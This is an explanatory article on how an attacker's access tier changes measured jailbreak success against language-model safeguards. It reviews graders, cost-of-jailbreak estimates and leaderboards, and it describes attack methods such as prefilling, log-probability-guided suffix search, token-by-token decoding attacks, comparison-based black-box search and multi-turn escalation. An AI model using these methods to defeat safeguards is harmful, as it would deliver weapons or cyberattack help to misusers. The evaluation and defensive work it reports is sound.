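# How an attacker's access to an AI model changes the measured strength of its misuse safeguards

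## Access tiers, safeguards and how attack success is measured

Some developers of large language models keep a model on their own computers and sell access to it through a chat product or a programming interface (API) for customers' software. Others publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download and run it. In both cases, a model that can explain toxicology to a nurse can also help a poisoner, so developers add safeguards against misuse. Developers and outside testers then attack those safeguards to find out how well they work. They usually report the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack obtained a harmful answer.

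That percentage depends on what the tester was able to do, as well as on the model and its safeguards. One tester may only be able to send messages, while another may be able to read the probabilities behind each word, write the opening of the model's answer, train the model on new examples or edit its weights. The set of operations open to an attacker or tester is the access tier. A safeguard that stops nearly every attack at one tier may stop very few at another.

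### How a model produces an answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a request, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the text, and the computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, which Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, a paper on attacks through token probabilities, write in this form:

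p(answer) = p(x₁ | request) × p(x₂ | request, x₁) × p(x₃ | request, x₁, x₂) × …

The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make up an answer with probability 0.36. Software usually works with the logarithms of these numbers, called log-probabilities, which can be added instead of multiplied. A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero it always picks the most probable token, and higher values give improbable tokens a better chance.

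A refusal is thus one of many possible continuations. If a model begins a refusal with probability 0.99, it begins some other way in about one of every hundred samples. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, whoever wrote them, which is why prefilling (writing the first words of the model's answer) is an attack.

### The layers of safeguard

Refusal training is the innermost layer. Developers train the model on examples until it declines harmful requests, and the effect is stored in the weights, so it goes wherever they are copied. Developers also place filters around the model. These are separate programs that screen requests and answers, and some also read the model's intermediate reasoning or internal activations. The outermost layer is account monitoring, in which the provider examines what a customer sends over days or weeks and can close the account. Monitoring matters most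 against an attacker who needs many tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, describes such an attacker as racing to find a weak model before attracting enough attention to get caught.

Filters and monitoring work only while the provider runs the model. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark of jailbreaks, the techniques that get a model past its safeguards, shows how much protection can depend on them. In one test, a second language model kept rewording each harmful request and succeeded on 79.5% of requests against a small open-weight model from Mistral. A guard that reads the model's internal activations cut the success rate by 96%, to about 3%. An attacker who downloads the same model has no reason to install the guard, so the 79.5% rate applies to them.

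### Four access tiers

| Tier | Operations it adds | Safeguards that stay in force |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Send messages, read answers, ask again, continue a conversation | Refusal training, filters, account monitoring |
| API controls | Write the system prompt (standing instructions to the model), invent earlier turns of the conversation, set the temperature, attach tools; with some providers, read log-probabilities or prefill the answer | The same three, without any protective instructions in the chat product's own system prompt |
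| Fine-tuning API | Train the model further on one's own examples, on the provider's computers | Filters, monitoring and any screening of the training examples; the training can weaken refusals |
| Full weights | Read and edit weights and activations, compute gradients, run the model privately and without limit | Refusal training only, until the attacker removes it |

The order of the tiers follows *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, which holds that, resources aside, stronger access brings an auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. Details within a tier can still determine whether an attack works. Wang and colleagues discuss an older attack that needs the 500 most probable tokens at each step. Commercial APIs usually return at most 20, so their customers cannot run the attack, although the tier nominally includes log-probabilities.

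The access tier needed to find an attack can also differ from the tier needed to use it. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes input-space attacks, which change only the text sent to the model, from tampering attacks, which change its weights or activations. Some input-space attacks use gradients to find that text, which requires access to the weights. An attacker can run that search on an open-weight model and then send the resulting text to a closed model through an ordinary chat window. Tampering requires the weights, whether released or leaked, or a fine-tuning service.

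Reports of safeguard tests do not always state these conditions clearly. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) concludes that readers need to know the auditor's access and methods to interpret an audit properly.

### What counts as a success

Attack success rate has at least two definitions. Xu and colleagues divide successful attempts by all attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the more common definition, the share of requests for which at least one of up to K answers succeeds. Suppose a tester sends ten requests ten times each, and eight of the requests get one harmful answer each. The attack success rate is 8% under the first definition and 80% under the second.

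Both need a grader, a person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful. The cheapest kind, keyword matching, looks for stock phrases of refusal and calls everything else a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, objected that many such "successes" contain nothing an attacker could use. Their replacement, the StrongREJECT score, uses a language model to judge whether the answer is a refusal and to rate it from 1 to 5 for how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

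score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets 0, and so does a willing answer that is entirely vague and unconvincing.

Souly and colleagues checked graders against 1,361 answers that hired raters had scored. On the 0-to-1 scale, keyword matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Keyword matching also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order. Its rank correlation with the human ranking was −0.39, compared with 0.85 for StrongREJECT. Souly and colleagues developed StrongREJECT, so they are not ideal judges of it, but *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) later compared six graders and also found that StrongREJECT did consistently well on two datasets. Answers that are neither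 refusals nor clearly useful remained hard for the graders to classify.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader alone can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models, using 50 harmful requests, and graded the answers with keyword matching, a classifier trained on human preferences, and the language model Qwen3 following StrongREJECT's instructions. They counted a Qwen3 score above 0.5 as a success.

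| Test | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages, three models | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested fictional scenes, three models | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording, three models | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, one answer each | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unchanged requests to Llama 2, 100 answers each | 100% | 80% | 50% |

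Translation ranks first among the eight attacks by keyword matching and last by the StrongREJECT criteria. One reason is that some answers merely translated the request back into English. Nguyen and colleagues found this in 31 of the 50 answers they read from Vicuna, one of the three models. The classifier scored translation far higher than Qwen3 did and the fictional scenes far lower, so neither grader was consistently stricter. The three models are old or small and nobody validated the Qwen3 grader in this setting, so the table is weak evidence about current products. But it shows that a success rate is close to uninterpretable unless the grader is known.

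The success rate also depends on the cut-off score above which an answer counts as a success. With a cut-off of 0.5, if every answer's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6, the mean score rises by 0.2 but the success rate rises from zero to 100%.

Grader errors can even create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express the expected measured rate as

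measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the grader is right 80% of the time on each. On one system, the grader catches 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.60. On the other, it catches 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 0.46.

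### Repeated tries and the cost of a jailbreak

If each try on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For p = 0.01, that is 1% after one try, about 60% after 90 and 98% after 392. The last two rows of the table above show measured results for repeated tries. Llama 2 refused or failed every unchanged request when each was tried once, but within 100 tries it gave an answer that passed the strictest grader for half of them. Nguyen and colleagues estimated 42% after informally reading the answers themselves.

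Two models with the same average single-try success rate can have very different rates after repeated tries. Suppose two models each score 10% on ten requests. The first always answers one request and never the other nine, so its rate stays at 10% however many tries the attacker makes. The second has a 10% chance of answering each request on every try, so after 50 tries it has answered more than 99% of requests at least once, on average. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a version of this in Llama 2. Raising the temperature left the single-try rate near 20% over most of the range but increased the rate over 49 tries, because more requests went from no chance of success to a small one. They also fault a 2023 comparison that reported 89% for a new attack and 31% for an established one, because the new attack could choose from 392 answers per request and the established one had only one.

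An attacker who wants sustained help needs something reusable. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the technical report behind FAR.AI's ranking, call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, and estimate what finding one would cost. Their imagined attacker tests each candidate on 8 requests, discards it if it fails more than half, and runs the survivors on up to 103. The cost is roughly

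price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success

with a surcharge when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other. Suppose one candidate in ten passes the first screen. The attacker then spends 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate. If one candidate in fifty proves universal and an attempt costs ten cents, the bill is about $88.

This measure also depends on the researchers' choices. FAR.AI's announcement gives a cost of $24 for cyberattacks with xAI's Grok 4.5, which corresponds to money spent divided by jailbreaks found. The cost is $206 for an attacker who uses the quick screen and $954 for one who skips it. The ranking of the four models tested stayed the same in all the sensitivity checks, so it is more reliable than any of the dollar figures. The 75% threshold also affects the results, because a model vulnerable to a hundred attacks that each succeed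 on 70% of requests would count as having no universal jailbreak.

Success rate alone doesn't show how many tokens an attack uses or how consistent its results are. Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier surveys and benchmarks judged attacks by success rate only. In their own tests, three attacks had average success rates of 67%, 58% and 55%. On a small Llama model, the 58% attack used about 444,000 tokens and the 55% attack about 900. The 67% attack had the highest success rate of the thirteen tested but was also the least stable, because its results on the same question varied most from trial to trial. Stability here is a standard deviation, so an attack that fails all ten trials scores as stable as one that succeeds in all ten, and the figure is meaningful only alongside the success rate.

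### What follows from one tier to the next

Fix one model and one set of safeguards. Suppose that every attack possible at tier 1 is also possible at tier 2, because the attacker at tier 2 can do everything the attacker at tier 1 can and something more. The worst case at a tier is the highest success rate that any attack possible there can reach. The maximum over a set cannot be lower than the maximum over a part of it, so

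worst case at tier 1 ≤ worst case at tier 2

Access to full weights removes filters and monitoring, but the inequality still holds because a filter that only blocks can turn a successful attack into a failed one, never the reverse. The argument can fail if the tiers are not fully nested. For example, a chat product may have a memory or search feature that the API lacks, or the provider may filter API traffic more strictly. Some attacks are then possible at the "lower" tier but not at the "higher" one.

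The inequality holds only for the worst case. An average over a list of attacks can fall when a tester adds weak ones, and it can rank models differently from the worst case. Across Xu and colleagues' thirteen attacks, the average success rate was 16.8% against OpenAI's o1-mini, 23.2% against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The most effective attack reached 68.5%, 79.5% and 64.0% respectively, so Gemini had the highest average but the strongest safeguards in the worst case. All of these attacks work through prompts, because Xu and colleagues exclude prefilling and fine-tuning.

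Nesting also does not determine how two different models compare. Attacks might succeed on 5% of requests to model A in chat and 90% with API controls, and on 20% and 30% of requests to model B. Both models satisfy the inequality, but model A is safer than model B in chat and more dangerous through the API.

Che and colleagues point out that a test can give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because no tester can try every input. There are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. Timm and colleagues drew 1,500 attacks from a space of more than 100 million combinations, and left out methods that adapt to the target's responses. Against Grok 4.5, with the same access tier and safeguards, 63 of their 1,000 random combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 385 of the 500 that an experienced attacker had put together.

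They found no successful attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so they report only that the cost of one is above $14,200. This figure comes from the standard statistical rule that, after zero successes in n independent tries, one can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. It applies to someone drawing from the same pool of attacks in the same way, and an attacker with a better method could pay less.

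The lower bound also assumes that the grader doesn't overcount successes. A grader with many false alarms can push the measured rate above the true worst case, as keyword matching probably did for translation. More access cannot make a model safer, so when a test with more access gives a lower success rate on the same model than a test with less, the likely explanations are a weaker search, a different grader or different safeguards.

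## Tests with chat access only

A tester at the chat tier can only send text, read the answer and try again, so the attack depends entirely on wording. People write many jailbreaks by hand. Some place the request inside a story or a half-finished technical document, some claim an authority that would justify an answer, and some put the request into a code or a rarely used language. Refusal training works from examples, so it protects least well against forms the examples didn't cover. An encoded request may also pass a filter that works only on plain text. Timm and colleagues collected 67 such techniques for FAR.AI's leaderboard, mostly from research papers, code repositories, forums and chat servers. They adapted most of them because providers block the exact wording of widely circulated jailbreaks.

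Software can also write the prompts, with a second language model proposing one rewording after another, as in the attack on Mistral's model. Timm and colleagues separate static attacks, which the attacker chooses before seeing any answer, from dynamic attacks, which use each answer to choose the next attempt. Dynamic attacks can work against the best-defended models, where static attacks tend to stop improving. They take more resources because the search has to query the target repeatedly.

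An attacker can also use a long conversation, starting with a harmless overview and pressing for detail later, so that no single message looks alarming. A filter that reads messages one at a time will miss this, so Timm and colleagues advise providers to screen the conversation history as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, separates tests of static jailbreaks from tests of multi-turn ones.

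### A chat test measures the whole deployed system

A chat message passes through every layer of safeguards the provider has installed. When the answer is a refusal, the tester often cannot tell whether the model declined or a filter intervened, though the difference doesn't matter to an attacker. The measured rate therefore reflects the combined effect of the model, its filters and its settings on the day of the test, and the provider can change the filters the next day without changing the model.

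Testers have to decide which system to measure. *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, because a motivated attacker would encounter them that way. The UK government's AI Security Institute switched off the cyber safeguards for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), to find out whether the models could break into a well-designed company network. It warns that the results do not reflect public deployment. Tests without safeguards measure how useful a model's help is to an attacker, while chat tests of a deployed product measure how hard that help is to get.

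### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard, launched in July 2026, is the most detailed public comparison of this second kind. Timm and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 through the developers' APIs. They built each attack from a catalogue of 67 techniques: one of 23 ways of carrying the request, some of 21 additions such as an invented persona, at most one of 17 transformations of the text or its format, and sometimes one of 6 follow-up messages. They sent each attack as a single user message, with any follow-up scripted in advance. Because the catalogue includes techniques that use the system prompt or invented earlier turns, the test is a borderline case of chat-only access.

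There are 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose openly. The other half, which outside specialists reviewed, ask for technical information that has little legitimate use and give no purpose. The researchers screened attacks much as their imagined attacker does, on 8 requests per domain and then on 24 others. They ran an attack on all 72 if it succeeded on at least half of the requests each time. At the 75% threshold, a universal jailbreak had to succeed on at least 54. Only 36 of the 72 state a harmful purpose, so an attack that disguised bad intentions but failed on the technical requests could not pass.

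Without a jailbreak, the models rarely answered the harmful requests. Timm and colleagues sent each request ten times, and of the 360 attempts per model, Claude Fable 5 answered none, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered fifteen. With jailbreaks, the models differed sharply. Random combinations produced 18 universal jailbreaks against Gemini and 63 against Grok, while the experienced attacker's combinations produced 231 against Gemini and 385 against Grok. Neither set produced any against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

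The table gives the estimated cost of finding one universal jailbreak for an attacker who first screens candidates cheaply. It also gives the share of unmodified harmful requests that the provider's API rejected before the model generated anything, averaged over the two halves of the request set.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked | Claude Fable 5: blocked |
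|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Biological | over $14,200 | 82% | over $14,200 | 99% | 90% | 100% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% | 100% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% | 100% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, a universal jailbreak costs over $14,200 in all five domains. In every case where a provider blocked more than 80% of the plain requests, the researchers found no universal jailbreak. Grok and Gemini resisted universal jailbreaks in biology, where their providers filter heavily, but not in the other four domains. This is good evidence that a chat test measures the filters as much as the model. However, input filters cannot fully explain the results. OpenAI's API let through 99% of the chemical requests, and GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted every jailbreak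 in that domain, so refusal training or some later check must have stopped them.

FAR.AI's best-known figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are lower than those in the table because they are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The claim of a more than hundredfold gap compares that $58 with the $14,200 bound, which comes from the screening calculation. When the screening calculation is used on both sides, the gap between Grok and the two strongest models is still large, at least 139-fold in chemistry and 69-fold in cyber. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also describes the $58 attack as effective in every domain tested, but the technical report counts any jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and it reports no universal jailbreak against Grok 4.5 in biology.

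That biology result is somewhat doubtful because of the grader. It used three automatic checks, all run by a small OpenAI model, which had to agree that an answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful content. FAR.AI staff tested the grader by labelling 600 answers by hand. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 24% of the real successes, and the miss rate in biology was 33%. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% threshold. The misses cannot be spread quite evenly, because ten of the expert's attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Still, "no universal jailbreak in biology" is a weaker finding for Grok 4.5 and Gemini than it looks. The grader is less of a concern for the two strongest developers, Anthropic and OpenAI. Staff read 200 random attempts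 against their earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no real successes after rechecking their disagreements with the grader.

Timm and colleagues list several limits besides the lack of dynamic attacks. They did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Their dollar figures assume an attacker who already has their software. Specialists also disagreed about some chemical and explosives requests, which can have legitimate uses. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI said in an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one.

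The ranking is also getting old. FAR.AI promised an update with each major release, but in November 2026 its announcement still carried the July results, although OpenAI had by then released GPT-6.2 and Google had released Gemini 4. The July ranking does compare two versions of Grok, and it suggests that newer models are not reliably safer. Grok 4.5 fixed the biological weakness of Grok 4.3, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall against Grok 4.5. A separate ranking, *Adversarial Tales* (2026) from the security company F5 Labs, also shows a wide spread between developers, with July 2026 scores from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 down to 16 for Grok 4.3.

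### How long an expert needs

The AI Security Institute measures how many hours of skilled work its red team (specialists who play the attacker) needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its standard is stricter than FAR.AI's in one respect, because the jailbreak must extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards would give it. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on this work, Xander Davies adds that the attack should remain useful to someone throughout a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model.

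The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares biological misuse tests of two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the first system because a publicly known weakness still worked. An expert needed more than seven hours to jailbreak the second and had to invent a new attack. The two attacks worked about equally well once found. The Institute attributes the roughly fortyfold increase in time to extra layers of safeguards, including real-time monitoring, and faster repair of reported jailbreaks.

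A government summary, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as an improvement "between model generations". The evidence for that is thin, consisting of two systems that the Institute does not name. If they came from different developers, some of the difference reflects the developer and not the date. This is a real possibility, because the Institute found that some very recent releases could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. Progress was also much smaller outside biology. General ability did not help much either. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness.

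Expert time isn't directly comparable to API spending, because an expert, unlike FAR.AI's simulated attacker, learns from each refusal. At an illustrative wage of $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, about a tenth of the $14,200 bound. The systems differ, so this comparison doesn't estimate the cost of jailbreaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It does show why a bound on the cost of random search should not be treated as a bound on the cost of a jailbreak. The Institute's figure is also limited, because a single search can end early through luck.

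### An open-weight model attacked with text

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, but attackers do not need the weights to misuse it. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested it for FAR.AI through DeepSeek's official API, using requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every direct request, and they then tried three attacks.

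| Attack | Access it needs | Attacker's time | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak, unchanged | User message only | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Claim of special authority | User message and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled answer | User message, system prompt and prefilling | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Only the first attack belongs to the chat tier, and it was both the quickest and the most successful. It was written for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared on social media, and it worked on the new model unchanged. Extra access could not improve on its 100% success rate. *Security Stress Test* does not give the number of requests or identify the grader, so the gap between 99.6% and 100% means little, but grading errors could not plausibly produce rates this high if the safeguards were strong.

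The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so the attacker still gets answers of nearly the same quality. Its perfect refusal rate on direct requests did not predict its behaviour under attack. Several closed models in FAR.AI's leaderboard have the same gap between direct requests and attacks, but their providers can fix a known jailbreak on their own servers. DeepSeek can filter its own API but cannot patch the copies people have already downloaded, and Struppek and colleagues point out that a shared jailbreak stays useful against those indefinitely.

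### What "no jailbreak found" supports

The leaderboard shows a difference between models that luck does not explain. Of the 1,000 random combinations, 18 (1.8%) succeeded against Gemini and none succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. If GPT-5.6 Sol were as weak as Gemini, the chance of no successes in 1,000 independent draws would be 0.982¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in ten million. The result also shows that the strongest models withstand a broad range of public techniques, including many combinations that their developers had probably not seen.

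The same zero is much weaker evidence about the model on its own. By the 3/n rule, as many as 3 in every 1,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks, or about 300,000 across the whole pool. The expert's 500 failures add evidence, but one person chose those attacks and did not tailor them to any model. The Institute's experts, who adapt their attacks to how each system responds, had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested.

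A larger search makes a null result more convincing. OpenAI reports using over 700,000 GPU-hours (in Nvidia A100 equivalents), or about 80 years on one chip, for automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. The company also says it will keep searching after release and fix jailbreaks as people report them, so it evidently does not expect to have found them all. The value of those hours as evidence depends on how varied the search was, because even a million attempts at one kind of attack reveal little about another.

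People remain good at finding individual gaps in safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack contests, drew 4,508 participants to one in November 2026. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, they sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, a rate of 2.8%. Across the 24 ranked models, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. In the company's own tests of help with biological weapons, 2.9% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon.

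A model can have these break rates even if it has no universal jailbreak. Each break is one successful attempt, so a hundred breaks may come from a hundred different tricks that each work once. A trick that works once is enough for an attacker who needs a single answer, but it is of little use for a long project.

A model can also get a clean result by refusing too much. The Scale Labs leaderboard built on *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of national-security risks, therefore scores refusals of harmless requests as well as harmful answers. Artificial Analysis also combines the two, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first, but it gives more weight to refusing harmful requests. FAR.AI's 360 requests are all harmful, so its leaderboard doesn't measure how often a filter blocks legitimate questions. A provider that blocked every question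 about chemistry would match Claude Fable 5's result there.

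## Token probabilities and sampling controls

Someone with chat access sees only an answer or a refusal, so two refusals look the same even when one prompt brought the model much closer to answering. Some APIs expose that difference by listing the most probable alternatives to each token of the response, with their log-probabilities.

### What one number saves

Suppose a prompt makes the model open with an agreeable word 0.1% of the time, and a small rewording raises that to 0.2%. An attacker who sees only text will read 1,000 answers to the first prompt, on average, before meeting one agreeable opening. Telling the two prompts apart takes far more. The standard formula for comparing two rates is

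answers per prompt ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₂ = 0.002, the formula gives about 23,500 answers per prompt, or 47,000 in total. The attacker would then expect roughly 24 agreeable openings from one prompt and 47 from the other. An attacker who can read log-probabilities sends each prompt once and sees the number rise from −6.9 to −6.2.

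One improvement is rarely enough, but nine successive doublings raise the compliance rate from 0.1% to 51%. An automated search finds these improvements by trying thousands of small changes, most of which do nothing, and it has to measure every one. Testing 10,000 changes takes 10,000 queries with log-probabilities. Without them, testing at the starting rate with the same precision would take 235 million sampled answers. Sampling requires fewer answers as the rate rises, and distinguishing 10% from 20% takes only about 200 per prompt. Log-probabilities therefore help most at the start of a search, when the model almost always refuses.

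### The 2024 adaptive attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used token log-probabilities to guide an attack. They placed each harmful request in a hand-written template and added a string of 25 tokens at the end. A program then changed a few neighbouring tokens at a random position, keeping the change only if it raised the log-probability of an agreeable first word in the model's reply, and repeated this for up to 10,000 rounds. For harder requests, the search started from a string that had already worked on an easier one, a step they call self-transfer.

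The test used 50 harmful requests and counted an answer as a success only if GPT-4 graded it 10 out of 10. The table shows the success rates before and after the search.

| Model | Template alone | With guided search | With guided search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
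| GPT-4o, with its own template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

The search needed a reasonable starting point. With the general template, GPT-4o answered none of the requests, and adding the search barely helped. A template written for GPT-4o reached a 72% success rate before any search. On R2D2, an open model trained against an earlier attack of this kind, the search and self-transfer raised the success rate from 8% to only 12%, while a different template reached 90% on its own. GPT-3.5 Turbo required no search because the general template alone succeeded on every request.

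OpenAI's API returned only the 20 most probable tokens, but this did not protect its models because a prompt can usually bring the wanted word into that list. The API also returned slightly different log-probabilities when Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, which made the search less efficient but did not stop it. Earlier attacks had extracted probabilities through a parameter that lets customers favour chosen tokens, and they failed once OpenAI stopped that parameter from affecting the returned probabilities. Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities, so Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Claude with strings found on GPT-4, or with prefilling.

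### Building the answer token by token

In JULI, Wang and colleagues leave the prompt unchanged and use the probabilities to build the answer one token at a time. At each position, their program requests one token and the five most probable candidates from the target model. A small neural network, which they trained on 100 harmful questions with answers, adjusts those probabilities. The program then picks a token from the adjusted list, appends it to the answer and calls the API again.

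The method works because a model that refuses still assigns high probability to the words of a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100 such answers, more than 85% of the tokens were among the five most probable choices for several models. The small network contributes little knowledge of its own, since the answers it wrote without the target's probabilities were close to gibberish.

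Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, JULI's answers averaged 4.19 out of 5 for harmfulness, compared with 1.02 for unmodified requests. The attack needs both log-probabilities and a form of prefilling, in which the model continues text that the attacker supplies. A fixed agreeable opening without the probabilities scored 1.91, so the probabilities account for most of the gain on this model. They mattered much less on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where the fixed opening scored 2.09, JULI 2.52, and FLIP, a text-only attack that disguises the request, 3.13.

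The number of token probabilities an attacker can see also affects the results. On Llama 3 8B, a score for how informative the harmful answers were fell by more than a quarter, from 3.05 when JULI had access to probabilities for the whole vocabulary to 2.21 when it had access to only five tokens, though Wang and colleagues call the two results comparable.

*Reward Stealing Attack on Large Language Models* (2026) also steers a model through its exposed log-probabilities, using a signal prepared in advance. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, it succeeded on 75.2% of requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, compared with 52.8% for an established attack that appends an optimised string. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo is an easy target. In 2024, a hand-written template succeeded on 100% of a smaller selection of AdvBench requests, as judged by a different grader.

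### Attacks without returned probabilities

Guided search can still work when a provider stops returning log-probabilities. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, guided a search using only the model's text answers. Their program shows the target model two versions of a prompt and asks which is more likely to draw an agreeable answer. It keeps the preferred version, changes it slightly and asks again. Models were poor at rating a single input from 1 to 100, giving mostly the same few numbers, but much better at choosing between two inputs.

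| Model | Before search | Search with log-probabilities | Search with text comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | not available | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | not available | 40% |

An attacker with log-probabilities can still ask the model for comparisons, so the 56% on GPT-4.1 mini reflects a weaker search and doesn't show that attackers are better off without log-probabilities. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing directly for an agreeable opening triggers the model's defences, while asking it to compare two prompts looks harmless. They describe success as near-perfect on every model, but they report only 40% for Claude Sonnet 4. The method also fails if the model refuses to compare, as GPT-4o mini consistently did in jailbreak tests.

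The searches averaged between 5 and 79 queries per request, with a limit of 200, so a provider looking for thousands of near-identical messages might miss them. Zhang and colleagues recommend that providers train models to refuse such comparisons and watch for runs of similar queries.

An attacker can also estimate missing probabilities by sampling. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted JULI to interfaces that return only text in *Controlled Decoding Attacks on Black-Box LLMs*. Their program requests 50 continuations from the same point, counts how often each token appears, and gives every unseen token a small share of the probability. The estimate is crude, since 50 samples have only about a 5% chance of containing a token with probability 0.1%. On Qwen3-32B, the attack scored 4.06 out of 5 for harmfulness with real log-probabilities, 3.03 with the estimates, and 1.50 with a cruder method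 of smoothing the counts.

The method also takes 4,000 API calls to produce an 80-token answer with 50 samples at each position. Intervening only where the answer seemed likely to turn into a refusal cut that to 283 calls against Gemini 3.5 Flash, but lowered the score from 3.96 to 3.58. The best of four text-only attacks scored 2.99 against the same model. These results have two weaknesses as evidence about current products. Eighty tokens is about a paragraph, much less than an attacker would need for a long project, and the program rejected responses that contained hidden reasoning, which many of the strongest models now always produce. Gemini 3.5 Flash was also both a target and the grader.

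The attack still needs the model to continue text that the attacker supplies. A provider that withholds log-probabilities but allows these continuations therefore makes the attack weaker and more expensive but does not prevent it.

### Temperature and other sampling settings

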